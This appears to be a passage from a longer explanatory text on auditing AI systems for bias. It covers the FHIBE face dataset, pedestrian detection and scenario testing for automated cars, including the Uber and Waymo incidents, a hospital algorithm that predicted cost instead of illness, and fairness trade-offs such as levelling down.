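Older face datasets usually relied on annotators or software to guess people's traits. FHIBE's participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry, skin tone, hair and other features. They also described the weather, the lighting, the place and what they were doing. Annotators marked 33 points on each face and body and labelled the pixels in each of 28 categories, such as an arm or a piece of jewellery. The photographs came from 785 camera models, and the technical details came from the cameras' own records.

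These annotations let a developer check whether differences in pose, hairstyle or lighting explain a gap between groups. Xiang and colleagues tried this with existing models for eight tasks.

| Task | What the model does | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Pose estimation | Locates joints and other points on the body | Simple Baseline, HRNet, ViTPose |
| Person segmentation | Marks the pixels that show a person | Mask R-CNN, Cascade Mask R-CNN, Mask2Former |
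| Person detection | Draws a box around each person | DETR, Faster R-CNN, Deformable DETR, DDOD |
| Face detection | Draws a box around each face | MTCNN, RetinaFace |
| Face parsing | Labels the parts of a face | DML CSR |
| Face verification | Decides whether two pictures show the same person | FaceNet, ArcFace, CurricularFace |
| Face reconstruction | Encodes a face and rebuilds the picture | ReStyle |
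| Face super-resolution | Sharpens a low-resolution face | GFP-GAN, GPEN |

Across these tasks, models more often performed best for groups that were young, lighter-skinned or of Asian ancestry, and worst for groups that were over 50, darker-skinned or of African ancestry. But the pattern varied between models, so a buyer can't assume that one face detector has the same weaknesses as another. RetinaFace did worst at detecting the faces of men of African ancestry with skin type II, while MTCNN did worst with men of European ancestry and type IV. (Here "men" means people who use he/him pronouns.)

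### Tracing a gap to its cause

To look for causes, Xiang and colleagues trained a second model to predict the first model's score on each photograph from its annotations alone. The annotations that best predicted the score were possible causes. They also searched for traits that often occurred together with low scores.

RetinaFace detected women's faces more accurately than men's, and a lack of visible hair explained part of the difference. Men with no visible hair were often bald, and the detector had trouble finding their faces, while women with no visible hair were usually wearing close-fitting head coverings that left the outline of the face clear.

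Face parsing was worse for older people, largely because the model did especially badly with grey or white facial hair. Xiang and colleagues describe this as a previously unidentified bias.

For face verification, the researchers set each model's threshold so that it wrongly accepted 0.1% of pairs of different people, then measured how often it correctly accepted two pictures of the same person. All three models did so less often for women, and the researchers traced the gap to women's more varied hairstyles. They suggest that a developer could make the model less sensitive to hairstyle instead of collecting more pictures of particular groups, because collecting them can add to the surveillance of people who already face too much of it.

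The annotations also helped explain why two test sets gave opposite results. Person detectors did better on darker skin in FHIBE but better on lighter skin in FACET, whose subjects did not consent. Faster R-CNN made more errors when parts of the body were not visible. Among photographs that showed most of the body, the researchers found no significant difference between skin tones. That subset is smaller, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed.

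All of these explanations rest on correlations. To confirm the hairstyle explanation, a developer would have to retrain a verification model to handle changes in hairstyle and see whether the gap between women and men shrinks.

Xiang and colleagues also tested two models that combine images and text. CLIP, which matches pictures to descriptions, was more likely to choose a gender-neutral description for men than for women (0.69 against 0.38), and it tended to associate people of African or Asian ancestry with rural settings. BLIP-2 answers questions about pictures. When the researchers asked it what crime a person had committed, it gave abusive answers more often for men, darker-skinned people and people of African or Asian ancestry. Both models are much older than those behind current chatbots, so these results do not show how a chatbot would answer today.

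### What a set of this size can measure

FHIBE has enough people to compare broad groups, such as men and women, with hundreds in each, but not enough to compare most combinations of traits. Sorting the photographs by pronouns, age, ancestry and skin tone produces 1,234 groups, and the median group has nine photographs. Since the main participants submitted about six each, a typical group contains only one or two people.

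The researchers therefore looked for the best-served and worst-served groups only among those with at least ten people. Ten people are enough to detect a large difference in average scores, but not to show that failures are rare, since ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%.

Some groups are missing from FHIBE or hard to study with it. It has no children, and participants had to pass a short English test. Only 0.3% of the photographs come from low-income countries. Sony AI asked participants about disability but publishes only the totals to protect their privacy, so nobody else can use the dataset to compare results for disabled and non-disabled people. Hutiri and Hoag report that the project excluded residents of mainland China and of four American states, including Illinois, whose law was the basis for the lawsuits over IBM's dataset.

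FHIBE's photographs are also easier than many that a system will process in use. People tend to be close to the camera and in the centre of the picture, and many of the models did better on FHIBE than on collections of images from the web. A good score on FHIBE may therefore overstate how well a system will work on images from a street camera.

Developers can't use FHIBE to fill gaps in their training data. They may use it only to evaluate and reduce bias, and Sony AI permits training only for tools that mitigate bias. This keeps the test separate from the training data and limits what companies can do with participants' faces. The terms also forbid using the dataset to evaluate tools for law enforcement. This addresses the objection to surveillance, but auditors need another dataset to check whether a police system misidentifies some groups more often.

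## Automated driving: which road users and situations are tested

Developers can use a face dataset to test whether software finds a person in a photograph. An automated car must also predict where people will go next, so its developers must test it on situations as well as pictures.

Elaine Herzberg, 49, was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018 when an Uber test car struck and killed her. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Fortune (2019) reported that the car's radar registered Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before the impact. Hard braking stops a car travelling at 45 miles an hour in about three seconds, so the car had time to stop.

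The software first classified her as a vehicle, then kept switching between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. After each switch it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not detect that she was crossing the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because she was not at a crosswalk. Streetsblog (2019) quotes the investigators: "The system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." Uber could have run many tests with pedestrians at crosswalks without finding this fault.

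The omission was one of several causes. The safety driver, who should have braked, was looking at a phone. The NTSB also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment procedures, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired.

### More footage, same mistake

Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto, has described a similar failure. She tested several models for guiding cars through intersections on a recording of a friend who moves backwards in her wheelchair. All of them would have driven on and hit her friend. Treviranus was told that the models had not yet learned enough about people in wheelchairs and would get more data. When she tested them again, they made the same error with greater confidence. She presumes they had learned from the extra data that wheelchairs go forwards.

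Laplace's rule of succession, a simple rule of probability, shows how this can happen. If the training data contain *n* wheelchair users and all of them moved forwards, the rule gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next one will too. That is 99.0% after 100 people and 99.9% after 1,000. Driving models do not use this formula, but training on typical behaviour also shifts their predictions towards that behaviour.

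This is one person's account, without model names or error rates, so it cannot show how common the fault is. But it complicates the advice to collect more data on an underrepresented group, because the models had more examples of wheelchair users and still failed one who moved differently from the rest. Treviranus found the fault by testing that case.

### From a description to a single run

Dangerous situations are rare on ordinary test drives, so developers set them up, mostly in simulation and sometimes on a track with dummies. In scenario-based testing, they start with a description in words, such as "a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars". They then list the factors that could vary and choose a range for each. Finally, they pick one value for each factor to define a single test run.

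The following table shows an invented example with six factors and five values for each.

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Car's speed (km/h) | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 |
| Pedestrian's speed (km/h) | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| Pedestrian's height (cm) | 150, 160, 170, 180, 190 |
| Distance at which the pedestrian comes into view (m) | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 |
| Light | sun, cloud, dusk, street lamps, darkness |
| Road surface | dry, damp, wet, snow, ice |

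Each run also needs a rule for passing. A "no collision" rule would fail cars for collisions they could not have avoided. On a dry road, a car travelling at 60 km/h that starts to brake after half a second and then decelerates at 7 m/s² needs about 28 metres to stop. If a pedestrian comes into view 20 metres ahead, the car cannot stop before reaching them. The tester then has to decide how much the car should have slowed down, for example by comparing it with a careful human driver.

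### 15,625 combinations or 25 runs

The table has six factors with five values each, so testing every combination would take 5⁶ = 15,625 runs. Many faults depend on only one or two particular values, such as darkness plus a wet road, so testers often test every pair of values at least once instead, which takes 25 runs.

Twenty-five runs are enough for any two of the six factors to take each possible pair of values exactly once. The values of each factor are numbered from 0 to 4, and there is one run for each combination of *a*, the value of the first factor, and *b*, the value of the second. The other four factors have the values *a* + *b*, *a* + 2*b*, *a* + 3*b* and *a* + 4*b*, with 5 subtracted until the result is between 0 and 4. Fewer runs could not cover every pair, because any two factors have 25 pairs of values.

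Pairwise coverage can miss faults that need three values together. Any three factors have 125 combinations of values, and 25 runs can include at most a fifth of them. If a car fails only when a short pedestrian comes into view late and it is dark, there is an 80% chance that no run will include that combination. Covering every set of three values takes 125 runs, far fewer than the 15,625 needed to test every full combination. One pass per combination is also weak evidence when results vary from run to run, as the rule of three implies.

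Even full coverage tests only the factors and values in the table. The shortest pedestrian listed is 150 cm tall, so none of the 15,625 runs would include a typical six-year-old. The table also has no row for mobility aids, so every simulated pedestrian would walk. Adding mobility aids as a seventh factor with five values, including wheelchairs, would multiply the full set of combinations by five, to 78,125, but pairwise coverage would need only a few more runs than before.

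### Children, women and skin tone

Before software can predict a pedestrian's path, it has to detect the pedestrian. In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested eight published detectors on 8,311 street photographs from four datasets. Two annotators labelled the pedestrians' age group and sex, and one dataset already had skin tone labels. A detector draws a box around each person it finds. The researchers counted a person as found if the overlap between this box and the correct one was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered.

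The table shows the percentage of pedestrians missed, averaged over the eight detectors, from the final version of the paper.

| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8 | 18.8 | 37.7 |
| Children | 43.9 | 41.3 | 63.2 |
| Men | 20.3 | 17.2 | 33.2 |
| Women | 21.5 | 17.3 | 36.6 |
| Lighter skin | 30.2 | 27.3 | 47.2 |
| Darker skin | 29.7 | 27.2 | 44.0 |

All eight detectors missed a significantly higher share of children than of adults. The ratio between the two miss rates was largest for the most accurate detectors. Faster R-CNN, for example, missed 5.2% of adults and 26.1% of children. Children made up only 2.9% of the pedestrians with age labels, so its overall miss rate was only about 5.9%.

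Size is a likely cause of the gap, because the pedestrians the detectors missed tended to be small in the image, as children are. Li and colleagues also repeated the comparison with fewer adults and found much the same gap. They changed only the test images, so a shortage of children in the training data could also be a cause.

Their test also left out pedestrians who were very small in the picture or more than slightly hidden. In January 2026 a robotaxi run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. The child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. A test using these photographs could not have covered such a situation, although the crash does not show that the car was slow to detect the child.

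The finding on skin tone changed between versions of the paper. The first version, which gave the paper its title, reported that detectors missed darker-skinned pedestrians 7.5 percentage points more often. In the final version, detectors missed lighter-skinned pedestrians 0.4 points more often on average, which is not a significant difference. Three general-purpose detectors in that version did miss lighter-skinned people significantly more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 points. The Argument's *No, Waymos aren't racist* traces how the earlier figure spread through the press, and suggests that the researchers had switched to a better image set-up.

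The measured gap between groups can depend heavily on the scoring rule. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) tested eight versions of two detectors on one of the same datasets. It used average precision, a score that rewards finding people without false alarms. When a detector's box had to overlap the correct one by 75%, the score was 67.1% for lighter-skinned pedestrians and 55.9% for darker-skinned ones. With the usual 50% overlap, the scores were 92.0% and 91.4%. The detectors found both groups about equally well but drew less exact boxes around darker-skinned people.

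Wilson and colleagues had only 100 darker-skinned pedestrians in their test set. They calculated that confirming a true gap of five points would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned pedestrians. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) later found better results for darker-skinned pedestrians on nearly every measure. Together, these studies give good reason to think that current detectors miss children, but little reason to think that they miss darker-skinned people more often.

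### What darkness changes

In tests by Li and colleagues, darkness roughly doubled the average miss rate for adults. The gap between children and adults grew from 22 to 25 percentage points, and a gap of 3.4 points appeared between women and men. The Argument suggests that the gap between women and men may be due to chance, because the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number. All eight detectors missed more women than men at night, but they were tested on the same photographs, so their results are not independent.

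Neither study found darkness to be worse for people with darker skin, although many people expect it to be. Wilson and colleagues had just 15 darker-skinned pedestrians at night. Judging by the percentages they published, Li and colleagues had 119, and only 71 children at night. The average miss rate of 63% for these children is alarming, but it could be rather different in a dataset with more children at night.

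How a person is standing also affects detection. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians from 31 European cities. Detectors tended to do worse on people with their legs together and on people seen from the side, which is how a driver usually sees someone crossing the road. Hiding the lower body reduced detection more than hiding the head or shoulders. The study did not compare ages, sexes or skin tones. Test scenarios should vary both people's posture and which parts of their bodies are hidden, because a seated wheelchair user has no walking stance and a parked car can hide anyone's legs.

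None of these studies tested a complete car. Waymo's cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The Argument points out that skin colour should not affect radar or lidar, although children are still smaller targets. It also says that Waymo reports 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers have. This is strong evidence of a benefit on average, but it does not show how large the benefit is for children or wheelchair users.

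A car may also detect everybody and still treat them differently, which a detection test would miss. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) tests general-purpose language models on when to give way, a decision in which human drivers are known to show racial and gender bias. As the title indicates, the models can reproduce this bias.

### Stopping for a school bus, then driving on

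American drivers generally have to wait while a school bus with flashing red lights loads or unloads children. In October 2025 NHTSA began to investigate Waymo after a media report about a robotaxi that drove past a school bus's extended stop arm, close to students who were getting off (NHTSA, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of a software fault it found in autumn 2025. The software already had a feature to keep Waymo's cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo released a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With this method, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on.

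The recall report does not list the tests the August software had passed. The fault would not have shown up in a scenario that ended when the car stopped, or in a test of the old feature without the new prediction method. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such incidents. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The company considered its fixes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

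NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of another incident. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. A test of the driving software alone could not have found this problem, because the wrong answer came from a person. Test scenarios therefore have to include the remote staff, their screens and the time they have to reply.

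In November 2026 NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. The investigation covers 2,895 vehicles (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and police can issue a citation only if somebody records the violation.

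Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. Five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin that morning, and School Bus Fleet cites a survey that estimated about 39.3 million violations nationwide in a year. To compare robotaxis with human drivers, investigators would need to know how many stopped buses each group encountered.

Incidents involving schoolchildren are easier to document than those involving many other groups. School buses can carry cameras that record passing cars, and school districts collect the reports. According to St-Pierre, there were 19 in Austin and six in Atlanta. A wheelchair user who has a near miss usually has neither a camera nor an institution that counts such cases.

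### What the rules ask for

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, requires a car to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. This does not cover a child who runs out from behind a parked van, because the child is hidden at first and moving faster than the limit. The restriction is understandable for motorways, but it would make the requirement a poor test for a robotaxi in a city. A broader UN text on automated driving systems, drafted to cover city streets too, puts more weight on a safety case, the manufacturer's documented argument that its system is safe. The quality of the assessment then depends largely on which scenarios the manufacturer includes and whether the authority notices an omission.

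The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles that hold automated vehicles to at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers, but it does not list test scenarios. A careful driver would wait for a wheelchair user who is moving backwards, so the standard covers Treviranus's friend in principle, but only a test can show whether a car meets that standard.

The United States has no federal driving test that an automated system must pass before it carries passengers. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects afterwards. Its 2024 standard on automatic emergency braking specifies tests with adult and child dummies, but only the adult dummy is used in the dark, and neither is placed in a wheelchair. NHTSA also requires companies to report certain crashes. This requirement doesn't cover a vehicle that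 passes a school bus without hitting anybody, which may be why a media report prompted the first investigation into this behavior. After Herzberg's death, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require a safety self-assessment from anyone who tests a system still in development on public roads.

### Finding the situations that are missing

Developers can search their own driving records for hard braking, calls to remote staff and other signs of trouble, then turn each incident into test scenarios with varied speeds, positions and lighting. This works best for common situations. When NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the regulator judged that similar incidents had probably happened before. If a fleet of this size met someone moving backwards in a wheelchair once every ten million miles, it would have about ten such encounters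 a year, and some might leave no sign of trouble in the records.

Simulation can make rare events more frequent. The University of Michigan's *Crash-prone Ann Arbor intersection is basis for driving simulation* describes virtual traffic based on recordings from a busy roundabout, including its dangerous moments. The university's *Self-driving cars* (2026) reports that researchers later added more near misses to the simulation data used to develop driving software, and that tests showed a 90% improvement in a vehicle's safety performance. But a simulation based on recorded traffic tends to have the same gaps as the recordings. For example, if no wheelchair user crossed the roundabout during filming, someone has to add one to the simulation by hand.

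Disabled people can supply data that the records lack. For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers outdoors with wheelchairs, canes and walkers. They labelled nine categories of pedestrian, including people resting on a walker, people pushing an empty wheelchair, and people seated in a wheelchair that someone else is pushing. A scenario list with a single entry for "wheelchair" would merge several of these. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) also warns that wheelchairs vary in appearance, and provides 467 photographs solely for testing.

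Disabled people can also help decide what to test and build. For *Co-Designing Interactions between Pedestrians in Wheelchairs and Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), a researcher who uses a powered wheelchair worked with colleagues for five weeks on ways to help wheelchair users judge when to cross. They developed signals for the vehicle, the wheelchair and the street. This goes further than asking someone to try a finished car, because it can influence the design while changes are still easy to make.

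One tester cannot represent all wheelchair users. *Passable for Whom?* (2026) uses a survey in which 135 people with mobility aids judged from pictures whether they could get past pavement barriers. At least 80% of respondents gave the same answer in only 36 of the 260 combinations of picture and aid, and users of manual wheelchairs were split over an obstacle on which cane users largely agreed. A developer who wants to know where a robotaxi can safely drop passengers off should therefore recruit several users of each aid and keep their answers separate. Even a few testers can identify a factor missing from the scenario list, and developers can then run the hundreds of simulations needed to estimate how often the car fails.

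## A hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

The developer of an algorithm that American health systems used to choose people for extra care had trained it to predict cost instead of illness. More data on Black patients would not have corrected this error, whereas developers of automated cars can fill a gap in their data by filming more wheelchair users or adding them to simulations. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, published in Science in October 2019, traced the fault to the choice of target. The researchers could do this because they had the algorithm's inputs, scores and target, as well as records of how ill the patients later were, a combination that outside auditors rarely see.

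### What the algorithm was for

The algorithm selected patients for high-risk care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments, so places are expensive and scarce. Health systems and insurers apply similar tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates.

The algorithm calculated a risk score from a patient's insurance claims for the previous year, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, it asked their primary care doctor to consider enrolling them.

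Obermeyer and colleagues studied primary care patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as white. All had insurance. The Black group was large enough to measure well, unlike the 42 Black patients at one of the intensive care units described earlier.

The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Spending seemed a reasonable target because sick people tend to cost more, insurers already record every bill, and the programme was partly meant to save money. It was also the industry's usual target. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

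### Right about cost, wrong about illness

The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared the scores with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern, with more severe diabetes, kidney failure, anaemia and hypertension among Black patients.

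The two findings are consistent because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits, and more of their costs came from emergency care and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two broad reasons. Poverty can keep insured people from getting care, for instance if they lack transport or cannot leave work. Race can also matter directly, through discrimination or a lack of trust between patient and doctor.

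Suppose a health system spends $2,500 a year per chronic condition on white patients and $2,000 on Black patients. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five will each cost $10,000, so a model that accurately predicts cost gives them the same score. Training on ten times as many records of Black patients would only make the model's estimate of the $2,000 more precise. The model has correctly learned the inequality in spending, and the hospital uses the model's scores to decide who needs help.

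Two results from the study support this. Obermeyer and colleagues trained their own model to predict cost using the hospital's patients, which should have suited those patients better than a model built on national data. Black patients made up only 14.1% of its highest-risk group, compared with 17.7% for the commercial algorithm. The comparison is rough because they tested their own model on only a third of the patients. The commercial algorithm's developer also repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients from its national dataset and found the same bias.

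The algorithm did not use race as an input, so removing race would have changed nothing. According to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use race. There may be good reasons for this, but removing race from a tool's inputs does not change what the tool is designed to predict.

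### What a different target changed

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way on the same patients, changing only the outcome each model predicted. The table shows, for the patients each model placed in the top 3%, their share of all costs, their share of all active chronic conditions, and the percentage who were Black.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
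|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model that predicted illness selected nearly twice the share of Black patients as the one that predicted total cost. It also captured more of the population's illness, so it did the programme's job better. But it would have scored worse in a comparison like the Society of Actuaries', because its top group accounted for less of the total cost. A buyer who relied on that success metric would have chosen the model that was worse at finding sick people.

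The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation with the cutoff at the 97th percentile. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation shows the size of the gap, but it is a poor forecast of what a better algorithm would do, because it never replaced a white patient with a sicker white patient and it used patients' actual conditions, which a real model has to predict. The 26.7% from the retrained model is more realistic.

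The hospital's doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled as many patients from each band of scores as it did, but chosen them at random, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from each band would have given 26.9%.

After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the developer. In the developer's national data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer kept the same patients, inputs and training method, but replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. When the study appeared, they were still working on a version for release.

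### Why "fair" is not a metric

Obermeyer and colleagues looked for bias by comparing patients with the same score. They could instead have compared how often the algorithm missed sick patients in each group, or how often it selected healthy ones. Even with a perfect target, a system that performs equally well across groups on one of these measures will usually perform unequally on another.

The best-known dispute of this kind was about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that defendants it rated high-risk were equally likely to reoffend whether they were Black or white. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that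 both statements could be true, because the four quantities involved are tied together:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people without the outcome whom the system wrongly flags.
- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group that has the outcome.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, or precision, the share of flagged people who have the outcome.
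- TPR is the true positive rate, or sensitivity, the share of people with the outcome whom the system flags.

The identity follows from counting. Suppose a test for a disease has precision and sensitivity of 0.8 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In one group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people are ill and the test flags 400 of them. Since precision is 0.8, those 400 are 80% of everyone flagged, so the test also flags 100 of the 500 healthy people, a false positive rate of 20%. In the other group the base rate is 0.2, so 200 people are ill. The test flags 160 of them and 40 of the 800 healthy people, a false positive rate of 5%.

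A healthy person is thus four times as likely to get a false alarm in one group as in the other, although the test is equally precise and sensitive for both. A developer could lower the false alarm rate to 5% in the first group while keeping sensitivity at 0.8, but precision in that group would then rise to 94%, so a positive result would be more likely to be correct there than in the other group.

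In Chouldechova's data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If a prediction tool had equal precision and sensitivity for both groups, those base rates would make its false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for tools that give a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three requirements. Scores should be calibrated in each group, which means that about 30% of the people with a score of 30% should have the outcome. The average score of people who have the outcome should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who do not have it.

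A short calculation shows why these conflict. Call the average score *x* for people with the outcome and *y* for people without it. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

p = p·x + (1 − p)·y, and therefore p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x)

If *x* and *y* are the same for both groups, the right-hand side is the same, so the base rates must be equal too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *x* is 1 and *y* is 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conflict remains even if the requirements only have to hold approximately. The conflict also applies to scores that people assign without a computer.

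Somebody therefore has to choose which measure matters, and the best guide is the consequences of each kind of error. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) contrasts two hospital decisions. Emergency departments sort arriving patients by urgency, and a quick look at someone who turns out to be fine does little harm, so the main concern should be how often the system misses a critical condition in each group. A place in a care management programme is expensive, and giving it to one patient takes it from another, so the same score should mean the same level of need in every group.

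The choice of target comes first because it determines the base rates. Court records of reoffending depend on who gets arrested, and Obermeyer and colleagues note in the Science study that measured crime partly reflects closer scrutiny of some groups. To the extent that this scrutiny explains the difference between 51% and 39%, the identity correctly describes arrests but not crime.

### Equality by making one group worse off

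Even after choosing a measure, developers can equalise it across groups in a harmful way. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Developers can reduce the number of missed cases by changing the least certain "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk". This finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms, which at some point become too many.

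Suppose, for illustration, that this raises sensitivity for Black patients from 70% to 80%, while sensitivity for white patients is 90%. The remaining way to make the figures equal is what philosophers call levelling down, which here means changing some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". The system would then miss 20 instead of 10 of every 100 white patients who will develop cancer, and no Black patient would be better off.

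Few developers would do this on purpose, but common software does it automatically. Requiring equality does not set the level at which the groups should be equal, so a screening system that flags nobody meets the requirement. The software searches for the solution that makes the groups equal with the least loss of accuracy. Raising some uncertain predictions in one group and lowering some in the other loses less accuracy than raising one group all the way to the other's level.

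Mittelstadt and colleagues ran examples supplied with two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Both reached parity partly by lowering the better-served group's results. They also cite a study of image recognition in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap between groups but reduced average sensitivity in every group. Many reports give only the size of the gap, which would make this look like progress.

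Levelling down has some defenders. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe how Benton County in Oregon suspended all marriage licences while courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry. The suspension put pressure on the state and was meant to be temporary. A developer might likewise hold back a system's performance for the majority until it works for everyone. This tactic could be justified, but it requires a plan for restoring performance, which an optimiser that lowers a number does not provide.

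The leveling-down objection applies when one group loses something and nobody gains, as with the missed cancers. Changing the hospital algorithm's target was different because places were limited, so any that white patients lost would go to sicker patients.

### Minimum standards and worst-group targets

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with minimum rate constraints, which require a system to reach a minimum level of performance for every group. In the cancer example, a minimum sensitivity of 80% would make the developers improve results for Black patients without giving them a reason to worsen results for white patients.

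They tried this on census records, using a model that predicts whether someone has a high income. They gave each group its own threshold, generated many versions of the model, and discarded any version that another beat on both fairness and accuracy. When they required equal selection rates, the rate for the better-off group kept falling. When they instead raised the minimum selection rate, the worse-off group's rate rose until it matched the other group's, and then both rose together. This made the groups equal without levelling down, although very high minimums greatly reduced accuracy. These results come from the data used to set the thresholds, so they would be less tidy on new people.

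Minimum standards also avoid much of the conflict that Chouldechova identified. In the example with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, the test could have precision and sensitivity of at least 0.8 and a false positive rate of at most 20% in both groups. With unequal base rates, the identity rules out making all three measures equal across the groups, but these limits do not require equality. Some sets of limits will still be impossible for a given model, particularly where base rates differ widely.

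No formula determines the minimum performance a system should reach for each group. If the minimum is too low, it permits large gaps. For example, a minimum of 80% sensitivity would allow a system with 80% for one group and 98% for another. If it is too high, nobody can build a system that meets it. A developer can instead aim for the best possible worst-group performance, as the group DRO method described earlier does with training loss. This avoids having to choose a number, but one group with unusually difficult cases can then determine the whole design, and the result may still be too poor to use. A sensible buyer would set a minimum for every group, ask for the best worst-group result above it, and treat a gap between groups as a warning.

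None of these measures would have revealed the hospital algorithm's flaw if an auditor had applied them to its cost predictions. The algorithm would have met a demanding minimum standard for both groups, and its worst-group accuracy would have looked good.

### Auditing a target

The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* sets out how an organisation can check its algorithms' targets. The first step is to list every algorithm in use and make a senior person responsible for the list. The list can be hard to complete because staff may not think of a risk score as an algorithm.

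For each algorithm, the auditors write down the ideal target, which is what it should predict given the decision it supports, and the actual target, which is what it does predict. In the playbook's main example, a manager describes a tool as a "risk engine" that finds patients who need attention. The auditors discover that it predicts medical spending over the next year only by reading the developer's promotional material. In another example, a clinic wants to know which patients will choose not to turn up. Its model predicts missed appointments for any reason, so it also flags patients who have no way of getting there.

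The auditors then sort patients into bands by score and calculate each group's average on the ideal target within each band. If average need differs between groups in the same band, the algorithm is probably predicting the wrong target. A statistical test shows whether the difference at the programme's cutoff score could be due to chance.

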